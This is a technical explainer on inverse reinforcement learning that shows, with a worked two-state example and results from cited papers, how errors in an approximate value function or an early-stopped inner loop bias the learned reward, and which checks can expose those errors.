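# Instability of nested inverse reinforcement learning with approximate value functions

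## The two loops of inverse reinforcement learning when values are exact

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour, usually demonstrations by an expert, and searches for a reward function that would account for it. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate the inverse approach by noting that reward functions are hard to write by hand. Even inserting a peg into a hole from camera images takes a non-trivial reward function, whereas car makers can cheaply collect many demonstrations of driving from their customers.

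Unlike a copy of the expert's behaviour, a learned reward also supports predictions about conditions in which nobody observed the expert. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, call this counterfactual analysis. It can, for example, predict the best policy when the environment responds differently. Such predictions are only as good as the reward, which is usually learned with two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts the reward to make the expert's behaviour more likely. The inner loop solves a complete reinforcement learning problem for each reward the outer loop proposes. The theory is simplest when the inner loop's solution is exact.

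### Decision processes and policies

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

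A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps from now has weight γ^t, and the agent's objective is the expected sum of the weighted rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The same weights define the occupancy measure of a policy, which is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair. Pairs that the policy visits earlier or more often have higher occupancy. The expected discounted sum of rewards, or of any other function of the state and action, equals the function's average under the occupancy measure times 1/(1 − γ). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every reward function.

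The running example is a small decision process. The agent starts in state s0 and makes one choice. If it stops, it receives reward 0 forever. If it goes, it moves to an absorbing state s1, which it never leaves, and receives reward θ at every step there. The choice gives no reward, so the agent first receives θ one step later. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expert goes with probability 0.9. The inverse problem is to find θ.

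### The inner loop: soft values

For any positive θ, an agent that maximised only reward would always go, so the expert's occasional stops would have probability zero. Maximum-entropy methods avoid this by assuming that the agent values randomness as well as reward. At each step it receives r(s, a) plus the entropy of its own action distribution, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Worse actions then become less probable but not impossible, which suits human demonstrators, who often deviate from the optimum in complex tasks.

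The solution to this modified problem has a simple form. Write V(s) for the soft value function, the expected discounted sum of reward and entropy from state s onwards under the best policy, and Q(s, a) for the same quantity when the first action is fixed at a. They satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the next state. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum: it lies close to the largest Q when one action is much better than the rest, and above it when several are comparable. The best policy is the softmax of Q,

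π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

so the log-odds between two actions equal the difference of their Q-values. The scale of the reward now matters. Doubling all rewards changes nothing for a pure maximiser, but it makes a softmax agent less random.

In the running example, the values and the policy have closed forms. The agent has no decision to make in s1, so no entropy accrues there, and V(s1) = θ + 0.9 V(s1), which gives V(s1) = 10θ. Stopping has Q = 0 and going has Q = 0.9 × 10θ = 9θ, so the log-odds of going are 9θ and the probability of going is p = 1/(1 + exp(−9θ)).

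Larger problems have no such shortcut, and the usual method is soft value iteration, which starts from any guess for Q, substitutes it into the right-hand sides of the two equations, and repeats. This works because the substitution is a contraction. Suppose two guesses differ by at most ε at every state and action. Adding ε to every Q-value raises the smoothed maximum by exactly ε, so the two resulting V's also differ by at most ε. The reward is the same for both guesses and cancels, and the discount multiplies the remaining difference by γ, so after one sweep the guesses differ by at most γε. Zeng and colleagues state this as a lemma. It follows that the equations have exactly one solution and that soft value iteration approaches it from any starting point, with the worst-case error shrinking to at most γ times its previous value on each sweep.

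The running example converges at exactly this rate. Starting from zero, successive sweeps give V(s1) = θ, 1.9θ, 2.71θ, ..., approaching 10θ, and each sweep shrinks the remaining gap to 0.9 times its previous size. A tenfold reduction in error takes about 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 230 at γ = 0.99.

The argument assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Such a table is impossible for a robot with a dozen continuous joint angles, so practitioners use function approximation. They represent Q or V by a function with a limited number of adjustable parameters, now usually a neural network, and fit it to sampled experience. Changing the estimate at one state then changes it at others, so the proof for the table no longer applies.

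### The outer loop: likelihood and its dual

Now let the reward depend on parameters θ, which may be one number or the weights of a network. Each θ determines a reward r_θ, and through the inner loop a policy π_θ. Zeng and colleagues pose inverse reinforcement learning as the search for the θ whose policy makes the expert's actions most likely:

maximise over θ: L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

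subject to: π_θ maximises E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_θ(s_t, a_t) + H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose constraint is itself an optimisation. The entropy term makes the inner maximiser unique, so L(θ) is well defined. Gleave and Toyer point out that when γ is below 1, the discount weights in L mean the weighted product of action probabilities is no longer a normalised probability distribution over trajectories. The weights are there to make the likelihood agree with an older formulation.

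That older formulation is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is defined without using likelihood. It starts with features φ(s, a), which are measurable properties of states and actions, and computes the expert's discounted total for each feature. Many policies reproduce those totals, so the method selects the one with the highest entropy, on the principle that a model should assume nothing beyond what the data require. To solve this constrained problem, the method gives each feature constraint a multiplier that penalizes missing the expert's total. For fixed multipliers, the best policy is the softmax policy above with reward θᵀφ(s, a), where the reward parameters θ are the multipliers.

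Zeng and colleagues prove that the two problems are duals of each other when the reward is linear in its features. The likelihood is then concave in θ, so any point where its gradient is zero is a global optimum. At the solution, the log-likelihood equals minus the entropy of the policy. (Their theorem omits the minus sign, but their proof includes it, and it is needed because a sum of log-probabilities cannot be positive.) For a neural-network reward, the likelihood problem still makes sense, but the feature-matching justification and the concavity no longer apply.

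The entropy here is causal entropy, which counts the randomness in the agent's choices but not in the environment. Gleave and Toyer show why this matters in stochastic environments with an example simplified from Brian Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a safe two-step path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise lands in a state worth −100. A model based on the entropy of whole trajectories scores the lucky outcome as if the agent could choose it for a fixed penalty of log 2. With a small enough discount factor, the model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return. When transitions are deterministic, as in the running example, the two kinds of entropy are equal.

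### The reward gradient

The outer loop needs the gradient of L to improve θ. L depends on θ through the policy, which is the output of an entire optimisation, but the structure of the soft Bellman equations makes the gradient easy to compute in two steps.

First, rewrite the log-probability of an action as Q minus V, and expand Q:

log π_θ(a|s) = r_θ(s, a) + γ E[V_θ(s′)] − V_θ(s)

Sum this along the expert's trajectory with weights γ^t. The value of each next state enters once with a plus sign, as the future of the current step, and once with a minus sign, as the starting point of the following one. These terms cancel in expectation, and only the value of the starting state survives:

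L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t r_θ(s_t, a_t) ] − E[ V_θ(s_0) ]

So the likelihood is the expert's return under the proposed reward, excluding entropy, minus the optimal soft value under that reward. The cancellation requires the expert's transitions to follow the same probabilities as the model's. Gleave and Toyer note that a finite set of demonstrations meets this condition only approximately, but they consider the approximation reasonable for large datasets.

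The second step is to differentiate V_θ(s_0). A change in θ affects this value in two ways: it changes the rewards that the current policy collects, and it changes which policy is best. The second effect contributes nothing to first order. The policy already maximises the inner objective, so a small change of policy in any direction leaves that objective unchanged to first order. Economists know this result as the envelope theorem. What remains is the effect on the rewards alone, and the gradient is

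∇L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t, a_t) ] − E_{π_θ}[ Σ_t γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t, a_t) ]

The first term is the expert's expected reward gradient, and the second is the learner's. An outer step raises the reward where the expert's occupancy exceeds the learner's and lowers it where the learner's is higher. For a linear reward, ∇r is the feature vector, so the outer gradient is zero exactly when the expert's and learner's expected feature totals match.

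The running example shows where optimality enters. For an arbitrary probability p of going, the inner objective is 9θp + H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the choice. Its total derivative with respect to θ is

9p + [ 9θ − log(p/(1 − p)) ] × dp/dθ

The bracket is the difference between the correct log-odds and the log-odds of the policy in use. It is zero if and only if the inner loop has finished, so the short formula for the gradient requires an exact inner solution. In most bilevel problems, the outer gradient must include a term for how the inner solution changes with the outer parameters, and computing it typically means solving another linear system. Here that term is zero when the inner loop is solved exactly.

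Economists arrived at the same pair of loops independently. In John Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, the agent maximises utility exactly and places no value on randomness, but each action also carries a random shock that the agent sees and the analyst does not. If the shocks are independent draws from a particular extreme-value distribution, the analyst sees softmax choices. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show that the resulting gradient is the one above, and that for linear rewards the method is equivalent to maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Econometric work on dynamic choice is therefore directly relevant to inner-loop error in machine learning.

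Even a perfect optimiser cannot always recover a unique reward, because several rewards can be equally consistent with the same behaviour. Gleave and Toyer prove that adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward, an operation called reward shaping, leaves the softmax policy unchanged under all transition probabilities. Here φ can be any function of the state and is called a "potential"; it does not denote the features above.

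### One exact outer step

The running example has a single reward parameter, θ, and fixes the reward everywhere else at zero, so shaping causes no ambiguity and θ has a unique solution. The expert's log-odds of going are ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, and the model's are 9θ. Setting them equal gives θ = ln(9)/9 = 0.244. At this value the log-likelihood is −0.325, which is the negative of the entropy of a 90/10 choice, as the duality requires.

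The outer loop reaches the same number by gradient steps. The derivative of the reward with respect to θ is 1 in s1 and 0 elsewhere. If an agent goes to s1, this derivative contributes from the second step onwards, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The expert goes to s1 nine times in ten, so its term is 8.1. The learner goes with probability p, so its term is 9p, and the gradient is 8.1 − 9p.

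The outer loop starts at θ = 0. The inner loop returns V(s1) = 0 and log-odds of 0, so the learner goes half the time and its term is 4.5. The gradient is 8.1 − 4.5 = 3.6. With a step size of 0.05, the new parameter is θ = 0.18. Solving the inner problem again gives V(s1) = 1.8, log-odds of 1.62 and a probability of going of 0.835. The gradient falls to 0.59, and the next step takes θ to 0.209. After ten steps, θ is within 0.001 of the exact answer.

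Now suppose that half of all attempts to go to s1 end in the zero-reward state. The learned reward then gives log-odds of 4.5 × 0.244, or about 1.1, and predicts that the expert would go 75% of the time. A copy of the expert's policy would still predict 90%. Any error in θ carries over into the 75% prediction.

Each of those ten outer steps used a new, exact value of V(s1), which the formula 10θ gave directly. Without a formula, each step needs its own fixed-point computation. Sanghvi and colleagues describe this repeated dynamic programming as the main computational burden of both Rust's algorithm and its machine-learning counterpart. At γ = 0.9, an inner loop that starts from zero would need about 66 sweeps to get three correct digits, so the ten outer steps would take about 660 sweeps to learn one number in a problem with one decision.

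## How an error in the value function reaches the learned reward

In most applications, a neural network called a critic approximates the value function in place of the running example's formula 10θ. The outer loop uses the critic's estimates as if they were exact, so any error in them passes through the policy into the learned reward.

### An overestimate of 1.0 in the running example

Suppose the critic overestimates V(s1) by 1.0 for every θ, so that it returns 10θ + 1. The log-odds of going become 0.9 × (10θ + 1) = 9θ + 0.9. The outer loop stops changing θ when the learner goes as often as the expert, which now happens when 9θ + 0.9 = ln 9, so θ = 0.144 instead of 0.244.

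The training run shows no sign of the error. The learner goes 90% of the time, as the expert does. The computed gradient is zero, and the log-likelihood is −0.325, the best attainable. The critic's final values are correct for the expert's reward but wrong for the learned one. Its value for s1 is 10 × 0.144 + 1 = 2.44, which is correct under the expert's θ = 0.244 but 1 too high under the learned θ = 0.144.

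The policy depends only on the sum of 10θ and the critic's error, so the two cannot be estimated separately from demonstrations. An overestimate of δ in V(s1) has the same effect on the policy as an extra reward of (1 − γ)δ at every step in s1, so the fitted θ is too low by that amount. An underestimate makes θ too high.

The error in the learned reward affects predictions when the reward is used with a correct solver. With θ = 0.144 and exact values, the log-odds of going are 1.30, so the agent goes 78.5% of the time. In the modified environment, where half of all attempts fail, the learned reward predicts that the agent goes 66% of the time, compared with 75% for the correct reward.

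### From a Q error to a biased gradient

In larger problems the error passes through the same stages, and each stage has a bound. Let ε be the largest error in the critic's Q-values over all states and actions, and let π̂ be the softmax policy computed from the critic. π_θ still denotes the exact solution.

The policy comes first. Its log-probabilities are Q minus V, and if no Q-value is off by more than ε, neither is V, so

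|log π̂(a|s) − log π_θ(a|s)| ≤ 2ε

Zeng and colleagues use this inequality, which does not involve the discount factor, in their convergence proof. The factor of 2 is nearly attained when the critic overestimates a rare action by ε and underestimates all the others by ε. Only differences between the errors at a state matter, because an equal error on every action cancels in the softmax. In the example, the outer loop would have found the correct θ if the critic had overestimated both absorbing states by 1.0. But at θ = 0.244, Q is too high by 0.9 for going and correct for stopping, so the probability of stopping falls from 0.10 to 0.043, a change of 0.84 in its logarithm.

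The changed policy then visits different states. Total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, is a convenient measure here. With two actions, the probability of either one changes by at most a quarter of the change in log-odds, which is at most 2ε, so the action distributions differ by at most ε/2. The same limit holds for any number of actions. Now imagine two agents, one following each policy, that make the same random choices whenever they can. They part company with probability at most ε/2 per step, so by step t they have parted with probability at most (t + 1)ε/2. Averaging this over time with the discount weights gives a bound on the distance between the occupancy measures d̂ and d:

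TV(d̂, d) ≤ ε / (2(1 − γ))

At this stage, Zeng and colleagues' bound includes a constant C_d that they take from earlier work and leave unspecified, so the bound does not show how this stage depends on γ. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs, and they assume that every state can be reached from every other under every policy. The running example violates that assumption because no action leads out of s1, but the argument with two agents does not require it.

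Finally, the learner's term in the reward gradient is 1/(1 − γ) times the average of ∇r under the learner's occupancy measure. If ∇r never exceeds L_r in length, sampling from d̂ instead of d changes the term by at most 2L_r/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance. Hence

‖gradient bias‖ ≤ L_r ε / (1 − γ)²

Gradient bias here means the systematic difference between the update and the true gradient of the likelihood. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the time over which rewards accumulate, and the other from the time over which the two agents can diverge.

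| Quantity | Bound | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of an action | 2ε | 2ε | 2ε |
| Occupancy measure | ε / (2(1 − γ)) | 5ε | 50ε |
| Reward gradient | L_r ε / (1 − γ)² | 100 L_r ε | 10,000 L_r ε |

These bounds are worst cases, and they quickly become vacuous. The learner's term can never change by more than 2L_r/(1 − γ), so the last bound is informative only if ε is below 2(1 − γ), or 0.02 at γ = 0.99. The actual bias can be much smaller. In the example, at θ = 0.244, the learner's term is 8.61 when it should be 8.1. The bias is 0.51, while the bound is 100, because the agent makes only one decision and cannot make another error later.

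### From a biased gradient to a wrong reward

Gradient bias limits how far the outer loop can be trusted to climb. For a reward step of size α, the analysis by Zeng and colleagues rests on an inequality of this form, in expectation:

L(θ_new) ≥ L(θ) + α‖∇L‖² − α‖∇L‖ × ‖bias‖ − (a term of order α²)

As long as the true gradient is larger than the bias, a small enough step improves the likelihood. Once the gradient has shrunk to the size of the bias, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and the outer loop can stop anywhere in that region. In the example, it stops at θ = 0.144, where the true gradient is 1.03 and the bias cancels it exactly. The log-likelihood of the expert's choices under an exact solution for that reward is −0.371, compared with −0.325 at the optimum.

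A tiny gradient bias does not imply a tiny reward error when the likelihood is flat. Suppose the expert went 99.9% of the time instead of 90%. The correct θ would be 0.767, and the same overestimate of 1.0 would bias the gradient there by only 0.005, because a probability so close to 1 hardly changes. The fitted θ would still be too low by 0.1. Near-deterministic experts make the bias look harmless because their data contain little information about the size of the reward.

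### Why the gradient formula needs the inner optimum

A little algebra shows what the short formula for the gradient computes when the policy is not optimal for the current reward. Define the Bellman residual b(s, a) as the amount by which the critic fails the soft Bellman equation:

b(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − r_θ(s, a) − γ E[V̂(s′)]

where V̂ is the smoothed maximum of the critic's own Q-values. Moving b to the other side gives Q̂ = (r_θ + b) + γ E[V̂(s′)]. This is the soft Bellman equation for the reward r_θ + b, and that equation has only one solution. So the critic's softmax policy is the exactly optimal policy for r_θ + b, however bad the critic is for r_θ.

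In the running example, the critic's residual in s1 is (10θ + 1) − θ − 0.9(10θ + 1) = 0.1. The demonstrations determine the sum of the reward and this residual, which is 0.244 per step. The outer loop returns 0.144 as the reward, and the residual accounts for the other 0.1.

The same identity gives the correct gradient for the likelihood of the critic's policy. It is the short formula with ∇(r_θ + b) in place of ∇r_θ, and the usual update leaves out ∇b. This omission makes no difference if the residual b does not change with θ, as in the example. There, the update is 8.1 − 9p̂, where p̂ is the probability that π̂ chooses to go, and it is a true gradient of the wrong likelihood. The outer loop therefore converges smoothly to the wrong answer, so smooth convergence is not evidence that the critic is correct.

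When the residual does depend on θ, the update may not be the gradient of anything. Give the agent a third option: an action leading to a second absorbing state s2 with its own reward θ₂, and rename the original reward θ₁. A network shares weights between states, so suppose that raising θ₂ also raises the critic's value for s1 by half as much as it raises the value for s2. The critic returns V̂(s1) = 10θ₁ + 5θ₂ and V̂(s2) = 10θ₂. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 all three actions are equally likely, and differentiating the update gives:

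- Raising θ₁ changes the θ₂ component of the update at a rate of 9.
- Raising θ₂ changes the θ₁ component at a rate of 0.

These two rates would have to be equal if the update were the gradient of a smooth function, because both would be the same second derivative. Here they differ, so no function of θ₁ and θ₂ has this update as its gradient. Proofs that gradient ascent makes progress rely on an objective that each small step improves, and this update has no such objective. One can still analyze the update as the true gradient plus a bias, but must then show that the bias shrinks. If the critic also carries over values from earlier rewards, the update depends on the history of θ as well as its current value.

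### Outer objectives that need an inverse Hessian

With likelihood as the outer objective, the term for the inner solution's response to the reward vanishes at the inner optimum. With most other objectives it does not. Let w be the policy's parameters, ℓ(w, θ) the inner loss (minus the reward-plus-entropy objective) and F(w) an outer loss that judges the policy. At an inner optimum ∇_w ℓ = 0. Differentiating that condition shows how the optimal w moves with θ, and the chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

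∇_θ F = −(∇²_wθ ℓ)ᵀ (∇²_w ℓ)⁻¹ ∇_w F

The matrix to invert is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the inner loss with respect to every pair of policy parameters. A policy with 10,000 parameters has a Hessian with 100 million entries.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has an outer objective of this kind. Its learner interacts with the expert while inferring the expert's reward, as a car might with a pedestrian at a crossing. The outer loss is the negative of the learner's own return, and the inner problem is maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. To avoid computing second derivatives directly, Mao and colleagues perturb all parameters at once in a random direction and take differences. They show that this reduces the computation from quadratic to linear in the length of a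 trajectory. Their inner loop runs for a limited number of steps, and the hypergradient formula treats the intermediate result as optimal. A value error therefore biases the expert's inferred reward through the chain above, and the hypergradient is then computed by differentiating an optimality condition that does not hold.

Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the hypergradient to the ordinary likelihood objective. When the inner problem is solved exactly, this gives the same derivative by a longer calculation. Their contribution is to replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which takes less computation. This matrix averages the products of the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities, so it measures how strongly each parameter affects behaviour. Estimating it requires only sampled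 trajectories and first derivatives. They prove that at the inner optimum the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix times the weight on entropy.

The proof assumes that the inner loop has finished and that the policy can reproduce a distribution in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the environment's probabilities times the exponential of its total reward. Such a policy exists only for special rewards, because the paper models discounting as a random end to the episode. However, the identity holds whenever the policy class contains the soft-optimal policy and the inner loop has reached it. By the soft Bellman equations, the inner loss of any policy exceeds the minimum by the entropy weight times the discounted sum of its Kullback–Leibler divergences from the soft-optimal policy, and the curvature of that sum at the optimum is the Fisher matrix.

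The running example shows how quickly the identity fails elsewhere. Let w be the learner's log-odds of going and p the corresponding probability. The Fisher information is p(1 − p), and the Hessian of the inner loss is

p(1 − p) × [1 + (w − 9θ)(1 − 2p)]

The Fisher value and the true Hessian agree when w = 9θ. With the critic's overestimate, w − 9θ = 0.9, and at p = 0.9 the bracket is 0.28, so the Fisher value is more than three times too large. In the hypergradient, however, the factors p(1 − p) cancel, and the ascent direction is 8.1 − 9p for every p, the same as in the usual update. The Fisher version therefore also stops at θ = 0.144. Using the true Hessian would change the length of the steps but not the stopping point.

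Sampled Fisher matrices are also hard to invert, so Sevriukov and colleagues add a multiple λ of the identity matrix. They say that a small λ makes the outer loop unstable and a large one outweighs the curvature. Their results fit this only roughly. The final outer loss is 533 at λ = 0.001, 699 at λ = 100 and lowest at λ = 1, where it is 185, but it rises from 206 at λ = 0.01 to 428 at λ = 0.1. The same solver at λ = 0.001 has a loss of 219 in their next experiment, so these differences probably include a lot of noise. In that experiment, a compressed approximation of the Fisher matrix did slightly better than the full matrix, with losses from 182 to 205.

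### What convergence proofs assume about the critic

The total error in a critic has two parts. The critic may misjudge the current policy, and the current policy may not be optimal for the current reward. In symbols,

Q̂ − Q_θ = (Q̂ − Q^π) + (Q^π − Q_θ)

where Q^π is the exact soft value of the current policy π. Convergence proofs for inverse reinforcement learning tend to control the second bracket and assume away the first. Zeng and colleagues prove their guarantee for an algorithm that computes Q^π exactly at each iteration. Their practical version replaces this with a few steps of soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, which the theorem does not cover.

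A more recent proof has the same gap. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) treat the reward for each state and action as a random variable and try to recover its whole distribution. Their learner optimises a risk measure, which in most experiments focuses on the worst 5% of returns. They define the critic's tracking error at iteration k as the largest difference between the exact risk-sensitive values of the current policy and the optimal policy for the current reward. They also assume that each policy-improvement step is solved exactly. Under these idealisations and some regularity conditions, the average tracking error and the average squared gradient of the reward loss over K iterations both fall to zero as K grows, provided that the reward's step size shrinks suitably with K.

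The theorem's tracking error has no term for a network's failure to fit the values, although in practice the algorithm updates the critic with a single gradient step per iteration. A vanishing gradient means the algorithm approaches a stationary point, which need not be the best reward or even a good one. Wu and colleagues state that they do not claim to recover the true reward uniquely.

One of their experiments suggests that the critic matters in practice. On a simulated running robot with random rewards, they replaced the critic that learns the distribution of returns with a conventional one that learns only the mean. Performance fell from 1 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is their worst variant and 1 is their full method, and the reported spread rose from 0.02 to 0.31. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the critic's accuracy, because the conventional critic also lacks information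 that a risk-averse learner needs.

### Checks that expose the error

Matching the expert and reaching a zero gradient do not rule out a wrong reward, so other evidence is needed. The candidate that is easiest to compute is the Bellman residual, which needs only the critic and a batch of transitions. An exact critic has zero residual everywhere. By the contraction property, a residual of at most β everywhere implies a value error of at most β/(1 − γ), but a small residual on a batch of data implies much less.

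Even when the residual is measured perfectly, the value error can be 1/(1 − γ) times as large. In the running example, a residual of 0.1 can sustain a value error of 1.0, and at γ = 0.99 a residual of 0.01 would be enough. Substituting this into the earlier bound shows that the gradient bias can grow as 1/(1 − γ)³ relative to the residual. The signs of the residuals matter as much as their size, because for a fixed policy the value error at a state is the discounted sum of the residuals that follow. At γ = 0.9, this sum is 1.0 if the residual is +0.1 at every step, but only 0.053 if it alternates between +0.1 and −0.1. The value errors differ by a factor of 19 although the mean squared residual is the same, so a lower residual does not establish that one critic is more accurate than another.

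Missing data can hide the error completely. Suppose a batch includes the transition from s0 to s1 but no later transitions. A critic can then assign any value to s1, make the Q-value of going equal to 0.9 times that value, and have zero residual on the batch.

Random transitions cause the opposite problem. If θ = 0.244 and half of all attempts to reach s1 fail, the correct Q for going is 1.10, but the sampled target is either 2.20 or 0, so the exact critic has a squared residual of 1.21 on every such transition. A critic that returns zero everywhere has a squared residual of 0 on the same transitions. Averaging over many next states from the same starting point would fix this, but it requires a simulator that can be reset.

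Comparing the critic's value for a state with the measured return from that state avoids most of these problems. The measured return is the discounted sum of learned rewards and entropy over a long run of the current policy, averaged over many runs. In the running example, the measured return from s1 is 1.44 and the critic's value is 2.44, so the critic overestimates by 1.00. The comparison must use the learned reward because the critic estimates returns under that reward, not the true one. It detects only the error in the first bracket of the decomposition above. Even if the critic is perfectly accurate for a half-trained policy, the reward gradient will still be biased because the policy is not optimal.

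The most direct test of the reward is to freeze it, discard the policy and the critic, and train a new agent on it from scratch. If the reward explains the expert, the new agent should behave like the expert. In the example, the new agent goes 78.5% of the time instead of 90%. Starting from scratch is important because with the old critic, V(s1) would still be 2.44 and the agent would still go 90% of the time. That agent would even go the correct 75% of the time when half of the attempts fail.

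Retraining can also give misleading results. If the new solver makes the same systematic error as the old one, the error cancels again, so a different algorithm or a much larger training budget is a better check than a new random seed. If the new agent does badly, the cause may be the new training run rather than the reward. Training the same solver on the true reward, where researchers know it, helps to distinguish a bad reward from a failed training run.

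Zeng and colleagues include that control in a harder version of the test. They learned rewards from one demonstration by a simulated four-legged robot, then froze the rewards and used them to train agents on a robot with two disabled legs. Agents trained on the reward from their own method scored 188, those trained on rewards from three competing methods scored between −1 and 156, and those trained on the true reward scored 320. The best learned reward therefore produced 59% of the true reward's score, but not all of this shortfall can be attributed to the critic. Rewards that fit the old dynamics also do worse on the changed robot for other reasons, such as shaping, and a single demonstration leaves much about the reward undetermined.

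Sevriukov and colleagues kept the environment fixed, which isolates the reward better. They gave each method 24 hours, then froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it. On CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, the new policies reached the maximum return of 500 with all three rewards, but the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions under those policies ranged from 183 to 331 (lower is better). When a task has a maximum return, policies can therefore score the same even if their rewards differ greatly, and the likelihood of the expert's actions is the more sensitive measure.

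On their second task, a standard linear control problem, the reward learned by the method of Zeng and colleagues gave the best retrained return, −25.4 against the expert's −23.2. However, its ranking of trajectories had the lowest correlation with the true ranking, 0.91. The compressed Fisher method had the highest correlation, 0.97, but a return of −28.6. A reward can rank whole trajectories well and still make a new agent perform slightly worse, because the agent's choices depend on the sizes of the differences in reward as well as their order.

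## Stopping the inner loop early

The overestimate of 1.0 in the previous section was arbitrary, but stopping the inner loop before it converges produces an error of predictable size and direction. Stopping early saves computation because most of the 66 sweeps per outer step in the running example only refine the later digits.

### What a truncated inner loop computes

Each sweep of value iteration carries information about rewards back by one step. If the inner loop starts from zero and runs for n sweeps, the value of a state includes the rewards of the next n steps and nothing after them. With n = 5 in the running example,

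V(s1) = θ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) = 4.095θ

instead of 10θ. The log-odds of going are then 0.9 × 4.095θ = 3.686θ. The outer loop stops when they equal ln 9, at θ = 0.596, which is 2.44 times the correct 0.244. Because the learner counts only five payments, each payment has to be larger to make it go as often as the expert.

As with the constant overestimate, training appears to be working, but an agent that solves the problem exactly for θ = 0.596 goes 99.5% of the time. If half of all attempts to reach s1 fail, this agent goes 93.6% of the time, whereas the correct prediction is 75%.

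| Sweeps per outer step | V(s1) | Fitted θ | Probability of going, solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ | 2.441 | above 0.999 |
| 5 | 4.095θ | 0.596 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 6.513θ | 0.375 | 0.967 |
| 22 | 9.015θ | 0.271 | 0.920 |
| 66 | 9.990θ | 0.244 | 0.900 |

With n sweeps, the fitted reward is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − γⁿ). At γ = 0.99, five sweeps inflate it about 20 times, so enough sweeps for one discount factor can be far too few for another. The direction of the error depends on the starting guess, and starting from values that are too high would make the fitted reward too small. A warm start from the previous outer step's values has other problems, which the next section covers.

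A uniform inflation might be tolerable because it preserves the ranking of outcomes, but truncation does more harm when rewards arrive after different delays. Suppose going leads into a corridor of unrewarded states, so the agent first receives θ at step 8. The discounted total is then 4.305θ, and the correct θ is 0.510. After five sweeps, V(s1) is zero for every θ, so the learner always goes half the time. If the outer loop computes its update from full-length trajectories, the update is 4.305 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.72 at every θ. With a step size of 0.05, θ increases by 0.086 at each outer step, without limit.

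The cause is that the usual update leaves out the term ∇b from the previous section. A truncated critic's Bellman residual changes with the reward. In the original example with n = 5, the residual in s1 is −0.59θ, and leaving out its gradient only makes the update 2.44 times too long. In the corridor, the likelihood of the truncated policy does not depend on θ, so its true gradient is zero, but the usual update is nonzero. Including ∇b would stop the runaway, but θ would then stay at its initial value.

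### Short horizons by design

Some methods truncate planning on purpose and treat the horizon as part of the model. MacGlashan and Littman, in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (2015), proposed receding-horizon inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent plans h steps ahead, takes one action, and replans from the new state. Everything beyond the horizon has zero value. Unlike the usual update, theirs differentiates the truncated values, so it follows the true gradient of the short-horizon likelihood.

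A learner with a short horizon can still reproduce the expert's behaviour if the reward function is flexible enough. With a horizon of one step, a reward with the same structure as the infinite-horizon value function produces the same behaviour. In the first row of the table, for example, the reward fitted with one sweep is 2.441, which is the exact value of s1 under the correct reward. With a horizon of zero, MacGlashan and Littman attach rewards directly to actions, so the learned reward can take the shape of the Q-function and the method becomes plain imitation.

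Keeping the truncated solver together with its fitted reward helps only for changes that the solver can take into account, which excludes changes beyond its horizon. Suppose the agent now has a 50% chance of falling into the zero-reward state after each reward in s1. An exact planner with the correct reward goes 60% of the time. The one-step planner with its fitted reward of 2.441 still goes 90% of the time, because that reward includes the later rewards expected before the change. The five-step planner with θ = 0.596 goes 72% of the time.

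MacGlashan and Littman tested four horizons on a 30 × 30 grid with coloured obstacles, using four expert trajectories. They then gave the agent two new starting points and one new goal position, and counted the obstacles it hit.

| Method | New start 1 | New start 2 | New goal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (imitation) | 1 | 4 | failed | 0.27 s |
| h = 0 | failed | failed | failed | 0.40 s |
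| h = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| h = 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| h = 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

At h = 6, the learned reward sloped smoothly towards the goal, like the value function of the true task, whereas the true reward was zero almost everywhere and jumped at coloured cells. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the horizon, because the shorter-horizon planners had extra features giving the distance to the nearest cell of each colour and the 45-step planner did not. There were also only three test cases.

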